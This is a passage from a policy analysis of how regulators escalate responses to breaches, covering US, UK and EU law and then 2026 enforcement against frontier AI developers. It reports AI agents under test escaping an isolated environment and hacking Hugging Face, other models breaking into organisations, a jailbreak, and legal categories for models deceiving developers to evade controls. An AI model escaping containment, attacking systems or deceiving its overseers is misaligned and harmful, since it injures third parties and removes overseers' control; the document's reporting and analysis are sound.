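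The studies measure routine pollution, violations and inspectors' scores, not accidents. The closest outcome to an accident is bank failure, which Agarwal and colleagues studied. They found higher failure rates in states whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones. Individual banks that state examiners had treated more leniently were also more likely to get into severe trouble later.

This fits the view that leniency delays repairs until it is too late, but weak local economies are also a plausible explanation. State examiners were most lenient where the economy was weak, and banks in those places fail more often whoever examines them. The rotation of examiners makes the comparison of ratings convincing, but not the comparison of failures, because nobody assigned lenient examiners to states at random. The researchers also became more cautious, writing in their 2013 draft that inconsistent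 supervision harms the effectiveness of regulation and in the published abstract that it may.

Even a good experiment would be unlikely to detect an effect on accidents. Suppose a written escalation procedure halved a plant's yearly chance of a major accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 47,000 years of plant operation under the procedure and as many without it. In a country with 200 such plants, half in each group, the experiment would take about 470 years.

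Researchers therefore have to use earlier signs of danger, such as how long important safety equipment stays broken. These signs are reasonable substitutes if they are closely connected to the accidents that matter, but a simple count of violations may not be closely connected to them. The extra inspections in Gujarat produced more citations without finding more of the worst polluters. A regulator that wants to know whether its procedure makes anyone safer should at least count overdue repairs to critical equipment separately from late paperwork.

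## Who can hold a regulator to its escalation rules?

California's water boards failed for years to impose most of the fines that state law required. When a regulator skips a step in its own procedure, a neighbour of the plant might go to court, or an auditor might report it. A court's power to help depends largely on the rule's wording and which document contains it.

### Why US courts rarely review a decision to wait

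The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death-row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had approved them only for medical purposes. The FDA refused and the prisoners sued. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

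The Court reasoned that an agency has to consider whether it would win, whether it has enough staff and whether another violation matters more, and that it can judge these things better than a court. An agency that declines to act also usually takes away nobody's liberty or property, and its decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges, which US courts leave to the executive. The point about liberty and property is the weakest for hazardous technologies, since waiting may put a plant's neighbours in danger. The Court answered that Congress should decide whether judges are the right people to deal with lax agencies.

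Congress can do so by writing guidelines for enforcement into a statute. The Court contrasted the prisoners' case with a law on union elections, under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a member's complaint and "shall" sue after finding probable cause. The Court did not decide what would happen if an agency openly adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce while giving agencies plenty of room to set priorities.

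The presumption has protected the NRC. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, an appeals court refused to review an NRC decision not to take enforcement action, because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the agency's own regulations gave judges a standard to apply. The court also rejected the claim that the NRC had abdicated its responsibilities.

Even under a stricter statute, a claimant needs standing, which means showing a personal injury that a court order could remedy. The law review article *Law Enforcement as Political Question* notes that the Supreme Court has severely limited standing to challenge government inaction. A family living downwind of an ammonia tank would have a better chance than a campaign group in another state.

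### What "shall" and "may" decide

In 2013 another group of death row prisoners won a very similar case. Several states could no longer buy the anaesthetic thiopental from an American manufacturer, so they ordered it from a British wholesaler that had not registered with the FDA. The FDA let the shipments in. A federal appeals court ruled in *Cook v. Food & Drug Administration* (Ginsburg, 2013) that the FDA had to keep them out.

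Under the import law, the FDA "shall request" samples of drugs made in unregistered establishments, and a drug that appears to break the rules "shall be refused admission". The FDA pointed out that the criminal penalty provision in *Heckler* also used "shall". Ginsburg replied that the word governed only the punishment in *Heckler*, leaving the agency free to decide whether to recommend prosecution, whereas in the import law it governed both the trigger and the consequence.

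A legislature could therefore get very different results from two versions of the same clause. A permissive version might read:

> If an operator has not corrected a noncompliance within 60 days, the regulator may order it to stop using the equipment.

A mandatory version might read:

> The regulator must inspect the equipment within 14 days after the remedy period ends. If the operator has not corrected the noncompliance, the regulator must, within a further 7 days, order it to stop using the equipment, unless the chief inspector signs and publishes reasons for allowing more time.

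Suppose the ammonia plant still has its worn valve when the 60 days run out, and the regulator does nothing for a month. A neighbour who sued under the permissive clause would almost certainly lose, but under the mandatory clause, a neighbour with standing could ask a judge to order the inspection. If the inspection confirmed the fault, the judge could require the regulator either to shut the tank or to publish its reasons for waiting.

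The judge probably could not choose between the two. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts can compel an agency to take only a specific action that the law requires. If a law sets a deadline but leaves the decision to the agency, a court can enforce the deadline but cannot dictate the decision. For example, Congress once gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write certain regulations. A court could have ordered the commission to issue them, but could not have told it what to put in them.

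The duty to inspect matters as much as the duty to issue the order. Without it, the regulator could avoid shutting the tank by never establishing that the valve was still faulty, much as section 624 let DHS put off a determination. The FDA similarly argued in *Cook* that the words "if it appears" left it free not to look. The argument failed because the law required the agency to collect samples, and Ginsburg thought it would make no sense for Congress to require that without also requiring the agency to examine them. Officials would still have some freedom under the mandatory clause, since two inspectors might disagree about whether a repair was good enough.

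Mandatory wording can also rule out sensible leniency. The FDA told the court that it could not pursue every suspected violation among 21 million import entries a year. After the ruling, PharmTech's *Court Ruling Threatens Drug Shortage Remedy* reported that the agency might no longer be able to relieve shortages of vital drugs by allowing imports of unapproved medicines.

Legislators can reduce this drawback by writing an exception into the rule. The import law has one, which lets an owner post a bond and relabel a product to make it lawful. Ginsburg took this as further evidence that refusal was otherwise compulsory, because an optional rule would not need an exception. By the same reasoning, a clause allowing recorded deviations should make it harder for a regulator to claim that the default step was optional.

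### When the agency wrote the rule itself

Regulators write most escalation procedures themselves. Under the Accardi principle, named after a 1954 deportation case, a US agency must obey its own regulations while they are in force. The U.S. Supreme Court later applied the principle to a government employee whom the Secretary of State had dismissed on loyalty or security grounds. The Court overturned the dismissal because the department's regulations first required a recommendation from a particular official, and the Secretary had not obtained one.

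A regulation could similarly say that only the chief inspector may extend a deadline. But the Accardi principle protects people whose rights the agency affects, and an operator that gets an unauthorised extension is unlikely to complain. A neighbour who complains has to overcome *Heckler*, in which the Supreme Court left open whether an agency's own rules could give judges enough of a standard to review a decision not to enforce. Justice Brennan thought courts might still review a refusal to enforce a valid regulation. For now, a regulator runs a greater legal risk by skipping a promised warning than by waiting longer than its rules allow, so cautious government lawyers may favour leniency.

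Internal manuals are weaker still. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 81-29c* (1981) describes the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schweiker v. Hansen*, in which a benefits office employee wrongly told a woman who asked about a payment that she did not qualify. She applied in writing only when she learned the truth almost a year later, then received a year's back payments and sued for more. The employee had also breached the agency's 13-volume manual, but the Court held that the manual had no legal force, and that the government would otherwise be at risk every time an employee missed an instruction.

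Other decisions have been stricter with agencies. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court faulted the Bureau of Indian Affairs for withholding benefits under an unpublished restriction that its own manual required it to publish. An appeals court wrote in *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* that agencies must follow the rules they adopt to regulate other people's interests, even if those rules are not formal regulations. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether to enforce a manual for social security hearings. According to *Manual Override?*, two refused, while a third would send a case back if a breach of the manual had harmed the claimant.

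Komitee (2026), a January ruling in *A.C.R. v. Noem*, helps to reconcile some of these cases. In 2022 the US immigration service announced that it would consider certain young immigrants for deferred action, which means holding off deporting them. Its internal manual went further and told officers to weigh particular facts heavily in their favour. The service formally ended the policy in June 2025, but it had probably stopped following it in April without saying so. The judge ruled that the service had to apply the old manual to people approved between April and June, because an agency cannot silently depart from a policy still in force. For everyone else, the judge restored the public announcement while the case continued, but not the manual, which the service had openly changed and which stated that it created no enforceable rights.

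A regulator that no longer wants a 60-day limit in its manual can usually delete it. The NRC keeps its Action Matrix in an inspection manual, so a court would probably not stop the agency from loosening it.

Planning documents bind agencies even less. In the Utah case, a federal land plan said that an area open to off-road vehicles "will be monitored and closed if warranted", and environmental groups asked a court to order the monitoring. The Supreme Court held that such a statement is not a binding commitment unless the plan clearly makes it one, and warned that enforcing such statements would lead the agency to write much vaguer plans.

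The same could happen to escalation procedures, since an agency that fears lawsuits might replace "60 days" with "a reasonable time". To prevent this, the legislature could put the time limit in the statute. If it does not know enough to choose one, it could require the regulator to publish a limit in days for each type of fault.

### Britain and the European Union

Under the *Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006*, British regulators must "have regard to" the principles that regulation should be transparent, accountable, proportionate and consistent, and that they should act only where action is needed. This means they must consider the principles seriously but can depart from them for a good reason. The *Regulators' Code* (2014), issued under the Act, applies to nearly all regulators when they develop policies and procedures.

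Parliament extended the Act in 2016 to make most national regulators report on how the Code affects their work, but the government's page on the Code still lists this duty as not in force. A planned law would add other reporting requirements. The government's *Regulation Action Plan progress report* (2026) links these requirements to a stronger duty to support economic growth, so regulators' reports under that law might include little about overdue repairs.

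A published enforcement policy can have more force than the Code because of the doctrine of legitimate expectation. If a public body makes a clear promise or has a settled practice, the people affected can ask a court to hold the body to it, unless the body has a good enough reason to depart from it. British courts also expect public bodies to follow their published policies. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court ruled against the Home Office for detaining foreign former prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted the published one.

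An operator could use these principles to insist on a warning that the policy promises. Neighbours have a harder task, but English courts do not start from the American presumption and can review a decision not to prosecute, though they rarely overturn one. A neighbour's case would be stronger if the policy said that an inspector "will" issue a notice in stated circumstances, and weaker if the policy were labelled a guide, as HSE's model is.

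EU law allows a claimant to challenge an EU institution's inaction through an action for failure to act. The claimant first calls on the institution to do what the law requires. If it has not defined its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to go to court. A private claimant must normally show that the missing decision would have been binding and of direct concern to them. A reply that takes a clear position usually ends the claim, even if it is a refusal, although the claimant may be able to challenge the refusal separately. The procedure is therefore more useful for getting a response than for securing a sanction. It also covers only EU bodies, so someone living beside a French chemical plant would have to rely on French law.

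### What auditors, legislators and the public need

Most checks on leniency happen outside the courts. They do not require standing, but they do require paperwork.

| Who checks | What the regulator must have in writing | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditors** | A rule to compare the files with, and the date of every deadline and extension | Report how often officials departed from the rule |
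| **Inspectors general** | The name of the official who decided and the reasons, in a file that staff must keep | Investigate a particular decision |
| **Legislators** | Regular figures with a fixed definition of "overdue" | Question officials, change the budget or amend the law |
| **Neighbours, journalists and competitors** | A public register of violations and extensions, and published reasons for deviations | Compare operators and put pressure on the regulator |

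GAO had no rule on extensions against which to check the chemical security programme's files, and the programme's yearly figures did not show missed deadlines. At MSHA, most district managers had destroyed their files.

Members of the public can sometimes get a regulator's reasons even without a register. Justice Marshall noted in *Heckler* that US agencies must explain why they deny certain written requests. A neighbour could therefore ask the regulator in writing to enforce a missed deadline, and might get an answer to show to a journalist or a member of Congress, even if no court would review it.

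None of these people can order a regulator to act, and persuasion is slow. Two years after the Fed agreed to clarify its escalation procedures, its staff were still evaluating them. Auditors also tend to review decisions years later. Publishing the reasons for an extension works faster, because outsiders can object while the fault is still there. This would be most useful if the regulator had to publish its reasons within a few days of granting the extension.

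### Does openness help the wrong people?

When a regulator publishes a threshold, operators know how much they can get away with. If the ammonia plant knows it has 60 days to correct any fault, it may wait until day 59. If the repair costs £2 million and the company earns 5% a year on its money, the delay is worth about £16,000.

The regulator could remove this gain by charging £300 for each day of the breach, or £18,000 in total, without keeping the deadline secret. It could also reserve the power to act sooner where the danger is serious. Secrecy would probably favour large companies anyway, because a company with many plants can work out a regulator's habits from experience, which a small one cannot do. Regulators have a better reason to keep inspection dates secret, since operators could otherwise tidy up just beforehand.

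Written records can also create legal trouble. An operator facing a shutdown may demand the extension a rival received, and after an accident the victims' lawyers will look for a memorandum in which an official agreed to wait. US law generally protects the government from damages claims over decisions involving policy judgement, but not where a specific directive left the official no choice. A strict procedure could therefore expose the government to more claims. Officials might respond by recording reasons vague enough to fit any case.

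The first kind of claim is partly a benefit, since a regulator should be able to explain why it gave one plant longer than another. Accident claims are more serious, but leaving a decision unrecorded is also risky, because inspection reports and emails may still show that the regulator knew about the fault, without showing that anyone thought carefully about it. A legislature could also protect officials from damages for honest, recorded decisions while still letting auditors review them. Bland reasons are harder to prevent, but a form could require facts that someone can check later, such as the delivery date of the new valve and the safeguards in place until then.

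Secrecy is easiest to justify for security faults. A public register showing that a site's intruder alarm will be broken until October would help a thief. The regulator can publish the number of open faults, their severity and how long they have been overdue, without naming the sites. It can give the full register to auditors and legislators with security clearance, and release the details publicly once the operator has made the repair. But under that rule alone, a fault that is never repaired would never be made public. An official outside the regulator should therefore have to review any case still secret after a fixed period, perhaps six months, and decide whether it can stay secret.

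## How are breaches by frontier AI developers handled today?

Few authorities have written escalation rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, so neighbours, auditors and courts usually have no such rules to hold a regulator to. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence to train or release such a model. Some laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but officials largely decide case by case how to respond when a developer does not comply.

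China probably comes closest to requiring a statutory licence. Under 2023 rules, many companies must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government before they offer generative AI to the public. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so a developer needs no permission to train one.

### The order that shut down two models

The US government has forced a developer to withdraw models, apparently without accusing it of breaking any law. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to the government and a few dozen companies. In June it released Fable 5, which was essentially the same model with safeguards for public use. The law firm HSF Kramer and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration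 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describe the main events as follows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order that invites developers to let the government review new models for up to 30 days before release |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
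| 26 June | The government lets a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5; OpenAI restricts the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The administration reportedly finalises the details of its review framework but does not publish them |

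The Commerce Department imposed the ban under its export control powers and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched the models off for everyone. HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

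The public learned the government's reasons mainly from an unnamed official who spoke to Axios. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Officials seem to have been alarmed by a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had apparently reported to them.

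If the jailbreak gave strangers access to the model's hacking skills, the government had good reason to act within hours. Even a regulator with an escalation procedure needs a way to skip the early steps in an emergency. But the public cannot judge whether this was an emergency. Transformer objects that the government did not rely on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Department of Defense over limits on military use of its models, so critics could suspect that the government acted out of a grudge.

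An ordinary licence would have given Anthropic more protection, since a US licence holder is normally entitled to notice and a chance to comply before a suspension. But Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including these requirements and the usual right to judicial review. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and its models were available again after 18 days. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, sued. Legion has staff in Canada and claims that losing access seriously harmed its business.

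### Is this licensing without a statute?

The executive order says that it creates no mandatory licence or permit, and the administration has stressed that its reviews are voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that they are voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-5.6 openly and first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It then waited 12 days for approval to release the model more widely. No law required it to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

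HSF Kramer, which advises businesses and has less of a political stake, also doubts that developers can safely refuse a review. This part of the argument is convincing because the government has shown that it can make a release depend on its approval, which is the central feature of a licence.

The framework is also unpublished, unlike the conditions of a licence, which its holder can read. Outsiders therefore do not know what a model must do to pass or what happens if its developer later breaks a promise, and neither officials nor critics can show whether OpenAI and Anthropic were treated alike. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own, but it does not claim that this has happened.

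Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, and the Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Both critics object mainly to the lack of a published rule, and they might have accepted an equally harsh decision made under one.

### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They can be fined for failing to follow it.

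A developer therefore writes many of its own obligations, much as chemical facilities did under CFATS. This approach suits a technology that regulators do not yet understand well, but it lets a developer's cautious lawyers keep the promises vague. A company that promises to "consider" outside testing is much harder to catch in a breach than one that promises to finish it before release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register through a state portal by that date and, once the law is in force, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It imposes similar duties and requires independent audits of developers' compliance.

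These laws put very little between a breach and a penalty:

- **California:** Only the attorney general can seek the fine, by suing the developer. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it was. SB 53 does not require a warning or a remedy period first, and nothing obliges the attorney general to sue.
- **New York:** The higher maximum for later violations is a simple form of escalation by record. A new office, known as DIGIT, will oversee developers.
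- **Illinois:** An auditor may find a breach that the state would have missed. The audit is a way of detecting breaches, though, and does not settle how the state will respond to them.

The Paypers' comparison of the three laws mentions no warning stage, remedy period or binding order, although a short summary could leave such steps out. New York's registration deadline will be an early test. Officials can see at once whether a company has registered, which makes failure to register a clear trigger for enforcement. The state can take enforcement action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, so a developer that forgets might get anything from a phone call to a lawsuit.

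The fines are also small for companies of this size. Even $3 million is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer the New York law covers. In Harrington's model, a small fine can still work if a violation leads to much closer inspection, but the state must have a closer kind of inspection ready.

The light sanctions in SB 53 partly reflect its purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies to draw on. The law trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and gives public bodies some power to check. On this view, a late or misleading incident report is an especially damaging breach, because later policy would rest on bad evidence. *Trust but Verify* says that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information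 about serious incidents.

### California's case against OpenAI

The first big test of state enforcement came from an incident that SB 53 may not have covered. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days.

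Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. No court has ruled on these claims.

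The main claims rest on two older and much broader laws, against unfair competition and public nuisance, possibly because the definitions in SB 53 are narrow. As passed in 2025, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injuries at Hugging Face. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

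The older laws also allow remedies beyond fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could work much like licence conditions, except that a judge would write it after the accident and it would bind only one company.

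Bonta escalated from a formal investigation to a lawsuit in only about two months, and OpenAI's answers seem to have contributed to this. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of stonewalling. The complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, says OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and has published a technical report and an independent one.

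This sequence resembles the enforcement pyramid. But no published rule set a deadline for OpenAI to answer fully or specified what would follow if it missed that deadline. The next attorney general could wait a year in the same situation without having to explain why.

OpenAI also complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The complaint has some force, because Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests and California has not announced a similar suit against Anthropic. But the two cases may well deserve different treatment. Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He could answer the complaint more easily if his office had written down in advance how the number of incidents, the harm and the company's cooperation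 affect its response.

Other US authorities responded to OpenAI's conduct in different ways:

- Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 states that has asked OpenAI to explain the Hugging Face attack.
- The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*, citing Reuters, calls this the first official US enforcement investigation focused on the dangers of AI agents acting on their own.
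- Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

Official responses vary widely, from a letter with questions to a request to halt research. Some variation is inevitable because each office answers to different voters and uses different laws, but the consequences of an incident for a developer currently depend a great deal on which official takes an interest. So far, no authority appears to have fined a developer over the escaped agents, and California does not appear to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

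### The European Commission's new powers

The European Union has a fuller set of measures in a single law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers that range from evaluating a model to restricting access to it.

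| Measure | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request for information | To check whether a developer complies; each request sets a deadline for the answer |
| Evaluation of the model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU |
| Request to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model | Where necessary and appropriate; a request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
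| Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | For a deliberate or negligent breach, including a failure to supply information or give access to the model |

The Commission could fine a developer with turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, so its threat is much stronger than that of the three states.

Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" take each of these steps. The Act sets no deadline by which an unsatisfactory answer must lead to an evaluation, or an unrepaired fault to a fine. The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting any measures. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding. A binding promise would avoid the weakness of extensions granted by letter, but the Commission is not required to make one binding. Its clearest procedural duty,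 which protects the developer, is to share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine.

Many developers have signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and notes that the code is voluntary and exempts nobody from the law. When the code came out in 2025, the Commission said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately, and that it would enforce the rules in full from August 2026. This was forbearance under a written rule with an end date, which has been rare in the other industries.

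Signing the code still has some value, because the AI Act requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under it when setting a fine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance with the Act.

### From friendly talks to formal requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

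The second group had also not taken part in the AI Office's informal talks about compliance. The office therefore seems to have reserved formal demands for companies that did not respond to friendly contact, as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend. This is a sensible way to use limited staff. It would be easier to defend if the office published how long a company can stay in informal talks without producing a summary, since otherwise companies could use the talks to delay complying.

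The AI Office handled the escaped agents similarly. It sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Each company has now received two requests, and the Commission received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

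The Commission may open formal proceedings next. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, cites unnamed people who said the Commission planned to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Five months from incident to formal proceedings would not be especially slow, since evidence can take a long time to collect and the Commission gained its powers only in August.

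The Commission also has to show that the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents were in tests when they escaped. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree.

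The Commission can also argue that a poor risk assessment would itself be a breach, wherever the agents went and even if none escaped. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that stem from development as well as from use. This argument seems a better basis for enforcement, because a regulator could act on a badly designed test before anything went wrong. However, it may not work for unreleased models, including one of those in the Hugging Face attack.

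### What Congress might change

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Under the Act, the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations, and the largest developers would have to hire one to assess their safety measures continuously. The developers themselves would not be licensed, so the government could not respond to a breach by revoking a developer's licence.

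A developer could instead face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Submitting an audit 60 days late would risk a penalty of up to $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. A daily penalty grows with the delay without an official having to decide on each increase, though someone still has to bring the case.

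For emergencies, the bill sets out something much closer to an escalation procedure:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict the model. The developer gets notice and a chance to correct the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
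3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.

Each order would have to state its reasons and what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had none of these guarantees in June.

However, the time limits mostly restrain a Secretary who wants to enforce strictly. The verifier has 72 hours to make its referral, but Trahan's summary sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond and doesn't require the Secretary to explain a decision not to act. The chemical security law of 2014 had the same gap, because its time limits began only when DHS chose to make a determination. Congress would receive every order, but the public might never learn of a referral that the Secretary ignored.

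Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, registered evaluators would report imminent dangers within 72 hours, but the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show that a disaster was foreseeable and close, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

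Anthropic has an obvious interest in making a repeat of June harder. Still, a judge would be a useful check on a government that might be retaliating, and US courts can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. The high threshold is a bigger concern. A developer might repeatedly let agents escape, with each escape doing a few million dollars of damage. If the department could not show that a disaster was near, it would have to rely on whatever milder penalties the bill provides, even though each escape suggests that the developer has not fixed the problem.

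The November elections have made the fate of these proposals harder to predict. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and take control in January 2027. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and possibly a December floor vote on a combined package. If the Act does not pass before the new Congress meets, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

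*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may introduce it without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on frontier developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, independent verification and incident reporting. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules, and would require more incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois could then keep any stricter rules, and a developer that broke both state and federal rules could face two regulators, each deciding separately when to stop waiting and enforce.

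## What would an escalation procedure for a frontier AI licence contain?

Proposals to license frontier AI developers cover how to get a licence in much more detail than what would happen if a developer broke its conditions. The bills and company blueprints of 2026 contain some useful provisions, such as a seven-day remedy period and a ban on new releases until a developer corrects a fault. Anyone drafting a full procedure would have to infer the rest from older industries, and some of their lessons apply poorly to AI.

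### What licensing proposals leave open

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes three points at which a government could require a licence. Microsoft might need one for a data centre, and OpenAI might need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the model to customers. The conditions would cover security, testing and monitoring after release. Smith thinks speed may be a regulator's most important quality, but does not say how long a developer that broke a condition could keep its licence.

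Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes a little further. Training runs that broke the rules would have to stop, and the companies and data centres responsible might face sanctions "depending on their culpability". Governments could also bar a company that rejected oversight from accumulating advanced chips. This threat would be powerful against a company planning its next data centre, but weaker against one that already has its chips.

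In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to companies rather than to particular models. It might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They deliberately leave open what the law would require. Their argument matters for enforcement because some of the worst faults have nothing to do with a model's properties, such as failing to vet staff or quietly abolishing an internal safety check. If each licence covered only one model, a developer could do these things and might not break any condition.

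The US Constitution may also shape the procedure. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine "approval regulation", under which a developer must show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. They cite *Certified Safe*, a 2024 paper by Cole Salvador, on how aircraft certification could be adapted for this purpose. If a developer persuaded a court that such a rule restricts free speech, the rule would normally have to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, give applicants access to judges, and place the burden on the government to justify each refusal.

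Those safeguards concern refusals, but a suspension would probably be easier to defend if it had them too. A written escalation procedure could supply the first two. A condition about who can copy a model would also be easier to defend than a test of what the model writes, because a court might treat the test as regulating the content of speech.

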